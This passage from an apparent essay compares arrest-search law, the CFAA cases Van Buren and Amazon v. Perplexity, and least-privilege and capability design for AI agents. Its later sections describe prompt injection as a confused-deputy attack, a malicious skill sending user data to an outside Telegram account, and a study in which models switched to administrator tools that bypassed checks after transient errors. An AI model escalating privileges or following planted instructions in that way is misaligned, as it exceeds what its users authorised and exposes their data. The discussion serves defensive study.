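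Other courts have asked whether the person had the item in hand or on the body at the time of arrest. In *Perez* (2023) the First Circuit upheld the search of a backpack that a man had worn while running from police, although he was sitting handcuffed on the pavement when they searched it. The court followed its own 1975 ruling on a briefcase and said that *Gant* and *Chadwick* had "literally nothing to say" about things an arrested person carries. Kentucky's highest court reached the same result that year in *Bembury*, about a man who was holding a backpack when police arrested him after a drug sale. The Seventh Circuit had given the most practical reason in 1981, that "the human anatomy does not naturally contain external pockets". People therefore carry bags, and a rule that covered a coat pocket but excluded a handbag would make the search of the person rather arbitrary.

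That argument has some force, but it is hard to limit to handbags. Illinois's highest court has allowed police to search a laundry bag and a wheeled suitcase on this ground, and would include groceries in a cart. Washington's highest court allowed the search of a rolling duffel bag that was a car's length from its owner when officers opened it. Apart from the footlocker's weight and the longer delay before the search, it is not obvious why a wheeled suitcase counts as part of someone's body when a footlocker does not. The Tenth Circuit's test also has a problem, since a person can take off a coat about as easily as put down a purse.

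In *State v. Scullark*, a lone officer in Waterloo, Iowa, came to arrest Scullark over a report of domestic violence. Scullark, who was on parole and wearing a fanny pack round his waist, was crying and insisting that he could not go back to jail. When the officer began to handcuff him, Scullark pulled away, took off the pack and handed it to a woman nearby. The officer let him, to avoid making things worse, then handcuffed him and told the woman to stay where she was. She put the pack down, and the officer picked it up on the way out. About five minutes after the arrest, police opened it and found methamphetamine. The officer admitted at a hearing that Scullark could not reach the pack once he was handcuffed.

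In June 2025 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the search with one dissent. Oxley (2025) reasoned in *State v. Scullark* that the pack was attached to Scullark when the arrest began and so was an extension of his person, much like a pocket. The officer's admission therefore did not matter. She limited the rule to things in a person's "actual and exclusive possession" at or immediately before the arrest. She also thought that a person should not be able to defeat a search by playing "hot potato" and passing the bag to a friend.

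Justice McDermott dissented from Oxley's opinion. He thought the pack stopped being part of Scullark's person and became an ordinary possession when he took it off, and that neither of *Chimel*'s two dangers justified opening it. The hot-potato argument seems weaker than it first appears, because handing over the pack did not keep it from the officer, who told the woman to stay and then took it. The police could have kept the pack closed and asked a judge for a warrant, although they would have needed probable cause to get one.

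Iowa's lawyers, Bird, Wessan and colleagues, also argued to the US Supreme Court in *Brief in Opposition* that Scullark or one of the two women with him could have taken a weapon from the pack. The trial judge had made the same point about the woman who received the pack. *Chimel*'s definition mentions only the arrested person, but a gun in a companion's hand is as dangerous to a lone officer as one in the suspect's. The argument was strongest in the house, where the officer was outnumbered, and weaker outside, where other officers had joined him and the police were holding the pack. Even there, according to the majority, the companions tried to grab the pack's contents during the search.

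*The Moving Property Problem in Fourth Amendment Law* therefore describes the law in only some courts when it assumes that police can search a bag without further cause if its owner is carrying it. Sources differ on how many courts are on each side.

- Rubenstein and colleagues, who wanted the Supreme Court to take Scullark's case, counted eleven federal appeals courts and state high courts, with five requiring a present danger and six allowing the search automatically.
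- McCuskey, Williams and Mestemacher, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Court on West Virginia's behalf to reverse *Allman*. They counted eighteen courts, twelve of which they placed on the side of automatic searches.
- Bird and colleagues, who wanted the Court to leave Scullark's conviction alone, called the split "lopsided" and thought that only the Tenth Circuit and New Mexico's highest court might have decided his case differently.

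All of these counts come from parties to a lawsuit, and they differ partly because the cases are hard to classify. In *Perdoma*, for example, the court read *Gant* as a rule for cars but also asked whether the man could get to his bag. Still, the courts are clearly divided, and the judges of the First Circuit urged the Supreme Court to settle the matter when they declined to rehear *Perez*.

The Court has so far declined to do so. It refused to hear Scullark's appeal on 15 December 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2025) and West Virginia's on 23 February 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *West Virginia v. Michael Keith Allman*, 2025). These refusals leave both rulings in force in their own states without endorsing them. The UNC School of Government post advises officers not to search hand luggage based on an arrest alone while the law is unsettled, and to be more cautious when the luggage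 is larger or more time has passed since the arrest.

### Strip searches and the Canadian rule

Even the automatic search of the person has limits, some of which have little to do with distance. On 16 September 2026 the Third Circuit decided the case of Kyle Beatty, whom police in Williamsport, Pennsylvania, had arrested over traces of marijuana in a car. They patted him down in a shop with his consent, searched him again on the bonnet of the car after handcuffing him, and then drove him to the police station solely to strip-search him. They found no contraband in any of the searches.

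Bibas (2026) held in *Beatty v. Gardner* that an arrest does not by itself authorise a strip search. Outside jails and prisons, officers need probable cause to believe that they will find weapons, contraband or evidence under the person's clothes, and they also need a warrant or an emergency. Beatty still lost his lawsuit because the rule was not clearly established when the officers searched him.

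The inside of an arrested person's clothing is as near to his hands as anything can be, so a test based only on distance would permit this search before almost any other. Bibas explained that some privacy interests, such as those in phone data, outweigh the government's interests across a whole class of searches. But he didn't rest the decision on intrusiveness alone. He first found that neither of *Chimel*'s two dangers was present, and Beatty had already been searched twice before this third search. *Beatty* still shows that a court may accept that something is as close to the person as possible and exclude it from the search.

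Bibas also listed *Gant* among the cases that exclude a whole class of searches. That description is loose, because *Gant* still allows some searches of cars.

Canada's Supreme Court has dealt differently with places just beyond the person's reach. In *R v Stairs* (2022), police arrested a man in the basement of a house, looked round the basement living area, and saw methamphetamine. The majority upheld the search but set a stricter standard for such places when the arrest is in a home. Police may search the area within the person's physical control under the ordinary rule for arrests. To search a nearby area outside that control, they must have reason to suspect that the search will serve the safety of the police or the public, including the person under arrest.

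The Canadian rule makes the boundary of reach less decisive. If a court finds that a drawer was just outside the person's reach, *Chimel* rules out the search unless another exception applies, while *Stairs* requires the officers to give a specific reason for searching it. This helps when it is uncertain what a restrained person can do, because a small error about reach no longer decides the whole case. However, it also gives officers another standard to apply under pressure, and that standard, reasonable suspicion, is not a demanding one.

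### Inventory searches

Even when an arrest does not allow police to open a bag, they can often open it later for another reason. In *Illinois v. Lafayette* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to search and list a person's belongings when booking them into jail. Oxley gave the usual justifications, looking after the property and protecting officers against false accusations of theft. Neither reason depends on what the person can reach, and officers do not need to suspect that the bag contains anything illegal.

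The UNC School of Government post suggests that prosecutors in bag cases keep inevitable discovery as a fallback argument. Under that doctrine, a court may admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police would have found it lawfully anyway.

Lexipol's *Suppression, Gant, and the ‘Inevitable’ Endgame*, an article for police, describes the arrest of Allen, who fought several officers. According to the article, they removed his two cross-body bags, put them a few feet away, and restrained him with handcuffs and leg restraints. They then opened the bags and found guns, drugs and cash. The article calls a search based on the arrest "a tough sell" after *Davis*, but says consistent inventory procedures could save such a case.

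An inventory search does depend on the bag going to the station. In *Matthews* the Third Circuit upheld the search for a related reason, even though the man could not reach anything from the locked car. Police had arrested him in a public place, his luggage had to travel with him, and they were allowed to check it first. McDermott pointed out that Scullark's pack was different, because Scullark had handed it to someone in his own home, where it would have stayed if the officer had not picked it up.

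Officers can also influence this. Knapp asked to leave her purse in her truck or give it to her boyfriend, and an officer refused. If the police may always insist on bringing a bag along, a limit based on reach will often do little more than delay their opening it. A court that wants the limit to protect the bag's contents also has to ask whether the bag needed to go to the station.

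## Reach and digital data: Riley and Van Buren

When a court treats a bag as part of the arrested person, police may open it, but the size of the bag limits what they can find. A phone fits in a pocket but can hold years of letters, photographs and records of its owner's movements. In Riley (2014), the US Supreme Court stopped relying on physical reach to decide whether police may search a phone's contents. In Van Buren (2021), interpreting a computer-crime statute, it adopted a different limit, based on which parts of a computer system are open to a user.

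### Two phones

The US Supreme Court decided two cases together in *Riley v. California*. Police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration, found two handguns under the bonnet of his car, and arrested him. An officer took a smartphone from his trouser pocket and noticed the letters "CK" in front of some words, which he took to mean "Crip Killers", a gang term. About two hours later a detective searched the phone and found photographs of Riley beside a car that police suspected had been involved in a shooting. Prosecutors used some of the photographs at his trial for that shooting, and he was sentenced to 15 years to life.

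Brima Wurie had a simpler flip phone. Police arrested him after an apparent drug sale, and at the station they saw that the phone kept receiving calls from "my house". They opened it, pressed two buttons to find the number, and traced it to a flat. They got a warrant to search the flat and found crack cocaine and a gun.

Chief Justice Roberts admitted that a "mechanical application" of *Robinson*, the cigarette-pack case, might well support both searches, but all nine justices agreed that officers must generally get a warrant before searching the data on an arrested person's phone.

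Roberts went back to *Chimel*'s two purposes, protecting officers and preserving evidence. Data cannot be used as a weapon. Officers may examine the phone as an object, for instance to check for a razor blade between it and its case, but after that its contents endanger nobody. Roberts distinguished the phone from Robinson's cigarette pack, which may also seem harmless once the officer had hold of it. That officer did not know what was in the pack, whereas officers who search a phone's contents know that they will find data.

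The federal government and California argued that officers might learn from searching a phone that the suspect's friends were on their way. Roberts replied that *Chimel* was about what the arrested person might grab, and that neither government had shown that its concern was based on actual experience.

Riley and Wurie both conceded that police could take their phones and keep them while seeking a warrant, to prevent the destruction of evidence. Once an officer has the phone, the arrested person can no longer delete anything on it. The governments therefore worried mainly about remote wiping, in which someone else sends a signal that erases the phone, or the phone erases itself when it enters or leaves a certain area. They also feared that a phone would lock and encrypt its data before anyone could read it.

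Roberts thought remote wiping and encryption differed from the danger in *Chimel*, which was that a defendant would destroy evidence within his reach. Remote wiping is mostly done by people who are not at the scene, and encryption is an ordinary security feature. The briefs contained only a couple of anecdotes about wiping after an arrest. A power to search the phone would not have helped much, because officers are busy during an arrest and may not get to it for hours. They can instead switch it off, remove the battery, or put it in a Faraday bag, a cheap foil pouch that blocks radio signals. In a real emergency, a separate exception may let them search the phone at once.

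This part of the opinion shows that reach is a poor test for a networked device. People anywhere might be able to erase the phone, so a rule that counted everyone's reach would justify a search after almost any arrest. Roberts's remedy was to disconnect the phone from the network, which protects the evidence without anyone reading it.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but doubted that the two dangers had ever explained searches of the person. Police had long been allowed to read a diary or an address book taken from a suspect's pocket, even though the suspect could no longer destroy it. He cited nineteenth-century authorities that justified such searches by the need for evidence. His account explains the cigarette pack better than Roberts's does. It also means that phones need some other protection, which Alito, and in part the majority, based on the amount of private information they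 hold.

### Small pockets and small searches

The federal government had argued that searching phone data was "materially indistinguishable" from searching a wallet or purse. Roberts compared this to saying that a ride on horseback is materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon. The best-selling smartphone at the time held 16 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text or thousands of pictures. To carry that much on paper, a person would have to drag along a trunk like the one in *Chadwick*.

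Variety matters as well as quantity. A phone may hold an address, a prescription, a bank statement and a video, which together reveal much more than any one of them. The records can also go back to the day the owner bought the phone, or earlier. Learned Hand wrote in 1926 that searching a man's pockets was "a totally different thing" from ransacking his house. According to Roberts, that is no longer true if the pockets contain a phone, because searching the phone would typically expose far more than the most exhaustive search of a house.

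*Chimel* had limited searches by distance, with no separate limit on how much officers could learn. A separate limit was unnecessary because the pockets and drawers within a person's reach can hold only so many papers. A phone within the same reach can hold vastly more, so distance is a very poor guide to how much a search will reveal.

Many phone apps display files stored on a company's remote servers, and the owner often can't tell which files these are. The federal government conceded that a search on arrest could not extend to them. Roberts compared such a search to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and claiming that it let police unlock and search a house. The repository agent's forgotten storage key is this kind of key. Officers would not usually know which files were local, and Roberts did not think that promising future agency protocols solved this problem. In *Chatrie v. United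 States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had also carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google.

The Court rejected several narrower limits in *Riley*. One was the relevance ground from *Gant*, which would have let officers search a phone whenever they reasonably expected to find evidence of the offence on it. Roberts thought this would be "no practical limit at all", since even a speeding driver's phone might contain location data that proved the offence. A rule that confined officers to the relevant parts of the phone would restrict them little more, because they would not always know in advance where information was stored.

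California suggested letting police search a phone for any information they could have found on paper before phones existed. But a person might have carried one bank statement, not five years of them, and courts would have had to decide whether an email is equivalent to a letter.

The failure of the relevance ground suggests that limiting an agent to material "relevant to the task" may not restrict it much. The offence of arrest often rules out searching a car for evidence, but a coding agent could connect a bug to a great many files on a laptop, including old emails about the project. The limit would work only if someone had already decided which files counted as relevant.

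Alito pointed out that the warrant rule also has odd results. If one suspect has a paper phone bill and some snapshots in his pocket, and another has the same call record and pictures on his phone, police may examine the paper items without a warrant but need one for the phone. Alito accepted this because he saw no workable alternative, and he said he would reconsider if legislatures drew reasonable distinctions between kinds of information. Like *Belton*, *Riley* sets a fixed rule that will sometimes be wrong, but its errors protect privacy, and officers can still ask a judge for a warrant to search the phone.

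### Van Buren: open and closed parts of a system

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court had to decide when a person who breaks a computer system's rules about who may see what commits a federal crime. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used a police computer to look up a number plate for money. Brookings' *Reining in overly broad interpretations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* puts the expected payment at about $5,000. His login was valid and he was entitled to run plate checks, though not for this purpose.

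Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who exceed their authorised access. People exceed authorised access when they use it to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that much of the case depended on the meaning of the word "so".

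The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would make it a crime for an employee to break any clearly communicated limit on the use of information. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, read it as referring back to the only method the definition had mentioned, using a computer that the person is authorised to access. On her reading, an employee who is allowed to read certain files only on paper would break the law by opening them on the computer. If the employee is allowed to open them on the computer, doing so for a bad reason does not break this law.

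Barrett pointed out that under the government's reading, someone could lawfully take information from a folder in the morning but commit a crime by taking the same information in the afternoon for a forbidden purpose. She also wanted both parts of the statute to use "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter certain areas within it. The government's reading would have made millions of people criminals, such as those who break a website's terms by using a pseudonym.

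Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Roberts and Alito. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, he argued that Van Buren had no right to use his access to get the information for an improper purpose. Thomas gave the example of a valet, who may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

Thomas's view is closer to how people normally give permission. The police department surely did not mean to let its officers sell plate searches. Under his reading, though, prosecutors would have had to prove the user's purpose each time, and any workplace policy or website's terms could have set the limits. For a criminal statute, Barrett's narrower test seems better, provided that other laws cover the misuse it leaves out. Bribery, for example, is a crime whether or not it involves a computer.

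By analogy, the repository agent's token opens the gates to all 25 repositories. If the agent changes the wrong one, it has misused access it already had, and this kind of test would not catch the mistake. The operator would have to remove the token's access to the other 24.

Barrett's test also leaves unclear what counts as a gate. The Cato Institute's *Van Buren Decision Step Right Direction* points to a footnote where the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or contracts and policies can too. If only technical barriers count, the areas open to a user are roughly those the user can actually reach, but if written policies also count, the test depends more on what the user is permitted to do.

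Kerr (2021), in *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren*, argues that the decision supports an authentication test, under which a user breaks the law only by bypassing a check, such as a password, that limits access to certain people. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* finds it still uncertain whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, can make access unauthorized.

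### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sent such a letter to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

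Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon's other technical blocks failed, and in November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

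On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

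The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction about a week later. According to Stockopedia, Judge Tung suggested at oral argument that one could picture the user "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site with the Assistant's help, because only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

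The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called the conclusion legally and technically right. The conclusion is convincing about which computer connects to Amazon but less convincing about who controls the visit, because the user might only name a product while Perplexity's servers work out the steps.

The court held that Perplexity was probably not accessing Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. The ruling therefore does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a site's objection. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. If the users are accessing the site, they may also be the ones breaking its rules.

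The result also depends on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. An agent that operates a remote browser, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, might therefore fall outside the ruling even if it can reach the same pages with the same customer's password.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to keep Perplexity's agent off Amazon's site. That left in place the August ruling, which sent the case back to the trial court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

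## Least privilege and capabilities

The test in *Van Buren* depends on which parts of a computer system are open to a user. Someone still has to decide which parts to open and how. Least privilege concerns how much access to give. A capability is a means of giving it, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. A system can have either without the other, though writers on AI agents often mention them together.

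### How much access to grant

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or mistake. The principle also reduces the number of programs that hold a given privilege, so there are fewer to check if someone misuses it. In one of their examples, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but not print the whole passenger list. Police who want the list would have to ask someone more senior.

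Least privilege depends on other principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed alongside it. The system should deny access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in such a rule usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a rule that forbids access leaves access open and may never be noticed in ordinary use. The system must also check every access. If a program can get to a file by an unchecked route, its list of permissions is a poor guide to what it can reach.

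The arrest test in *Chimel* depends on what a person could do, whereas least privilege depends on what a job requires. Under least privilege, an agent should not have permission to read a public web page if it can finish its task without doing so, even though the permission is harmless. It may have the dangerous permission to delete a database if that deletion is its task.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

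The idea of a capability goes back to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* described a system in which each running process has a list of capabilities. Each capability names an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the process may do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves whoever presents it may access the object named on it.

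In the more familiar arrangement, the system keeps an access control list for each object, naming the users who may access it. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. The program supplies the file's name, but its right to use the file comes from the list.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how this separation can go wrong. Its story, which Hardy called nearly true, takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the company let it write to any file in the directory, which also held the billing records. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging notes. One user, who had no right to write to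 the billing file, typed its name, and the compiler wrote the debugging notes over the bills.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject output files outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but the directory wasn't called that when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The company changed the operating system so that a program could state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

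He concluded that the compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. It had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to keep the two apart. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to give it another for the debugging output file instead of typing a name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not hand one over, so the compiler would not need to check file names.

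The repository agent's GitHub token resembles the compiler's licence. It authorises the agent in all 25 repositories, and the agent supplies the repository's name separately in each request. If a stranger's comment on a public issue mentions a private repository, the agent can put that name in a request, and GitHub will accept the request because of the token. If the agent held a capability only for the repository with the bug, knowing the private repository's name would not give it access.

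*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent follows untrusted text while acting with the user's authority. The comparison holds only in part. Hardy's compiler followed a fixed rule about which output went where, so a separate capability for each file solved the problem. An agent chooses which of its capabilities to use, and may do so after reading untrusted text. If it properly holds capabilities for two repositories, a planted instruction may still persuade it to copy material from one to the other. Capabilities limit which resources the agent can reach, but they don't ensure that it uses them well.

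A capability can also grant far too much access. One that lets its holder read and write a whole disk is as hard to forge as one for a single file, but an operator who gives it to an agent for a small bug fix ignores least privilege. An operator can follow least privilege without capabilities by adding the agent to the access control list of only the repository it needs. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and warned that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Agents mostly have to use such older mechanisms because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, they work through access controls that engineers designed for people and conventional services.

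### Attenuation

The holder of a capability can often pass it on. Attenuation is the rule that the recipient may get fewer rights than the giver holds, or the same rights, but never more. If a right is a pair of an operation and a resource, such as reading repository 7, then each party holds a set of such pairs. Let R₀ be the user's set, R₁ the agent's, and R₂ the set that the agent gives to a helper agent. Attenuation requires

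R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀

and the same at every further step. A user who can read and write 25 repositories holds 50 pairs. The repository agent needs two of them, reading and writing one repository, and a helper that only looks for the faulty line needs one. However long the chain, nobody in it can end up with a right that the user did not have.

Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge, so a helper that works for two agents may receive different rights from each. Every grant then satisfies the rule, but the helper holds a combination of rights that neither agent had.

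Some systems write the limits into signed tokens, so that cryptography prevents a later holder from widening them. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a language model may have chosen the original scope. The signature protects that choice even if the model chose badly. The subset rule also sets only an upper limit, so someone still has to work out how much access each recipient needs. If the user gives the agent all 50 rights and the agent gives all 50 to its helper, nobody has broken the rule.

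### One call at five levels

Least privilege can apply at five levels each time an agent uses a tool: which tools it can see, whether it needs the call now, what inputs it supplies, what data comes back, and what rights it passes on. Suppose the repository agent is working on a bug that concerns dates and asks to read the file with the project's date code.

The software around the model first gives it a list of tools. For this task, the list should include the tool for reading files but not the email tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) argues that showing a tool to an agent gives the agent temporary authority. If an agent can see tools for sending and deleting email while it summarises a stranger's message, safety depends on the model refusing to follow any instructions in that message. Hiding a tool helps only if the software also rejects calls to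 hidden tools, because a model can name a tool that is not on its list.

The agent needs to read the date file now because it has not yet found the fault, but it will not need to propose a change to the maintainers until later. A list of tools fixed for the whole task would not reflect this difference.

The call takes a repository name and a file path as inputs. The same reading tool works in all 25 repositories, so a check on the tool alone would let the agent read any of them. A check on the inputs can allow the date file and refuse a file in an unrelated private repository.

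Even a proper call can return more than the agent needs. The date file might contain a password that a developer pasted in during a test and forgot. The software could hide the password or return only the functions that handle dates, but the omitted part might explain the bug. Permission to read the file also need not include permission to send it elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang draw this distinction for documents in general.

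Finally, a separate tool server may contact GitHub on the agent's behalf, and it needs a credential to do so. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile, because a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. For this call, the server needs a token that can read one repository. If it gets the user's token instead, it can also use the other 24 repositories, because the check on the inputs restrains only the agent.

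### How current systems decide

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system that checks which resources each call would affect and how. It is meant to replace all-or-nothing access, under which a user who wants an agent to add one event must give it access to the whole calendar. In AC4A, a permission pairs an action, such as read, write or create, with a description of a set of resources. The developer of a calendar application might arrange its resources in a tree of years, months and days. "Year(2026)::Month(March)" then covers every event in March 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so "Year(?)::Month(January)" covers every January.

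When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and the application determines which permissions the call requires. For each action, AC4A takes the resources the call requires and subtracts those covered by the granted permissions. The call goes ahead only if nothing is left over. If a call has to read events from January to March and the user has granted reading for only January and February, March is left over and AC4A refuses the call. Permission to write in March would not help, because writing is a different action.

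The application's developer writes the function that does the subtraction. The function can safely return a remainder even when the permissions cover everything. This error may wrongly deny the agent access, but it does not grant access the agent should not have.

AC4A can also control which parts of a web page a browser-using agent can access. Information can still leak through permitted data. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, an agent that may see only this week's events can infer one of next week's from an event marked "weekly".

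"Need" has a narrower meaning here than in least privilege, because AC4A works out what the call needs, not what the task needs. An agent asked to fit a meeting into a calendar might delete another event to make room. AC4A blocks the deletion if the user has granted only read and create permissions, but allows it if the user has also granted write permission, even though the user never wanted the event deleted. Sharma and Grossman say that their system enforces permissions and does not choose them. They demonstrate it with a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These case studies suggest that the design works with real services, but they don't measure how many attacks it would stop.

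Progent, another permission system, checks conditions on tool calls and their inputs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's policy automatically but widens it only with approval. This is sensible because widening a policy by mistake can expose private data, which is worse than refusing a legitimate call.

In CaMeL, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the agent first writes its plan for the task as a program. Standard code analysis can then trace the program's steps and how its data moves, to check whether the plan fits the user's goal. The approach assumes that what each tool does is clearly defined. A tool that reads a named file is easy to analyse, but one that can run any shell command is hard to analyse because it could do almost anything.

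Iyer and Babu instead control which tools the model can see. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, gives each tool a contract that lists its preconditions, effects, risk and required authorisations. The software shows the model a risky tool only if the tool belongs to a minimal sequence of steps to the goal and the required authorisations are already in place. In their example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed.

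To compare paths, the software adds up the cost of the steps and a penalty for risk:

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

In the experiments, each step adds a penalty of 1. Low, medium and high risk add a further 0, 1 and 4, multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily risk weighs against length. At the default of λ = 2, one high-risk step adds a risk penalty of 8, so the software chooses a path without risky steps even if it is seven steps longer.

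On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this method eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and the injected calls aimed at them. The perfect score on blocked calls follows partly from the design, since an agent can't use a tool that the software refuses to run. The more informative result is that agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. Both results held for seven hosted models. The defence failed when planted text could forge an authorisation, and it does not cover bad inputs to a tool that the agent is allowed to use.

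*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests by experiment whether suspect actions in agent skills are needed. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One real skill was supposed to chart a user's periods of concentrated work, but it also directed the agent to send the chart to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the user's machine and past commands. SkillScope generates tasks that suit a skill, then runs them with a suspect action removed. It counts the action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it.

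Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or almost 10%. SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that such actions run only for tasks that require them. In their tests, this cut the number of over-privileged actions triggered by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task.

Removing an action and checking whether the task still succeeds is a very direct test of need, but it can mislead. If a skill can fetch the same record in two ways, the task still succeeds when only one is removed, so both look unnecessary even though the skill needs one of them. Wu and colleagues are also right to treat authorisation as a separate condition. The repository agent may need to change a library in another repository to fix its bug, but that need does not by itself authorise the change.

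### When agents choose more powerful tools than they need

An agent may have several permitted tools that can do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose the less powerful ones. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education, each with a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so agents had no practical need for the more powerful ones.

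Each agent had up to five turns. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one left to try.

In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The model tried the ordinary enrolment tool, which returned a message saying that the service was briefly unavailable and to retry. The model then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks, and reported success.

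Six of the eleven models in the main test did something like this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

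Most models were more likely to use administrator access or bypass a safety check than to act on more people or systems than the task involved. This suggests that the repository agent may be less likely to act on its other 24 repositories than to use any administrator's tool on its list.

In these scenarios, every lower-privilege tool failed at first and no higher-privilege tool ever did, so the rates would probably be lower in a system where most calls work. The standard instructions also allowed the agents to try other tools after a failure, without stating a preference for less powerful ones. Still, temporary errors are common in real software, and operators often give instructions just as loose. The agents had access to all six tools, so a system that checks only permissions would have allowed all of these choices.

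Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method to two models, and both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks. But over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. An explicit instruction to prefer lower privileges and retry before escalating reduced such choices, but the effect weakened after tools failed.

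Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks. An attempt earned a base score of 1 if it finished with lower-privilege tools alone, 0.3 if it used a higher-privilege tool only after trying all the lower ones, and −1 if it used one sooner. The rate fell to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B and was 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection changed little.

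In both the training and the test, the first call failed and the second succeeded, so the models may have learned partly that retrying works. The test also could not show whether they had become too reluctant to use powerful tools, for example by retrying a broken tool indefinitely, because a less powerful tool was always enough.

### Needs that nobody knows in advance

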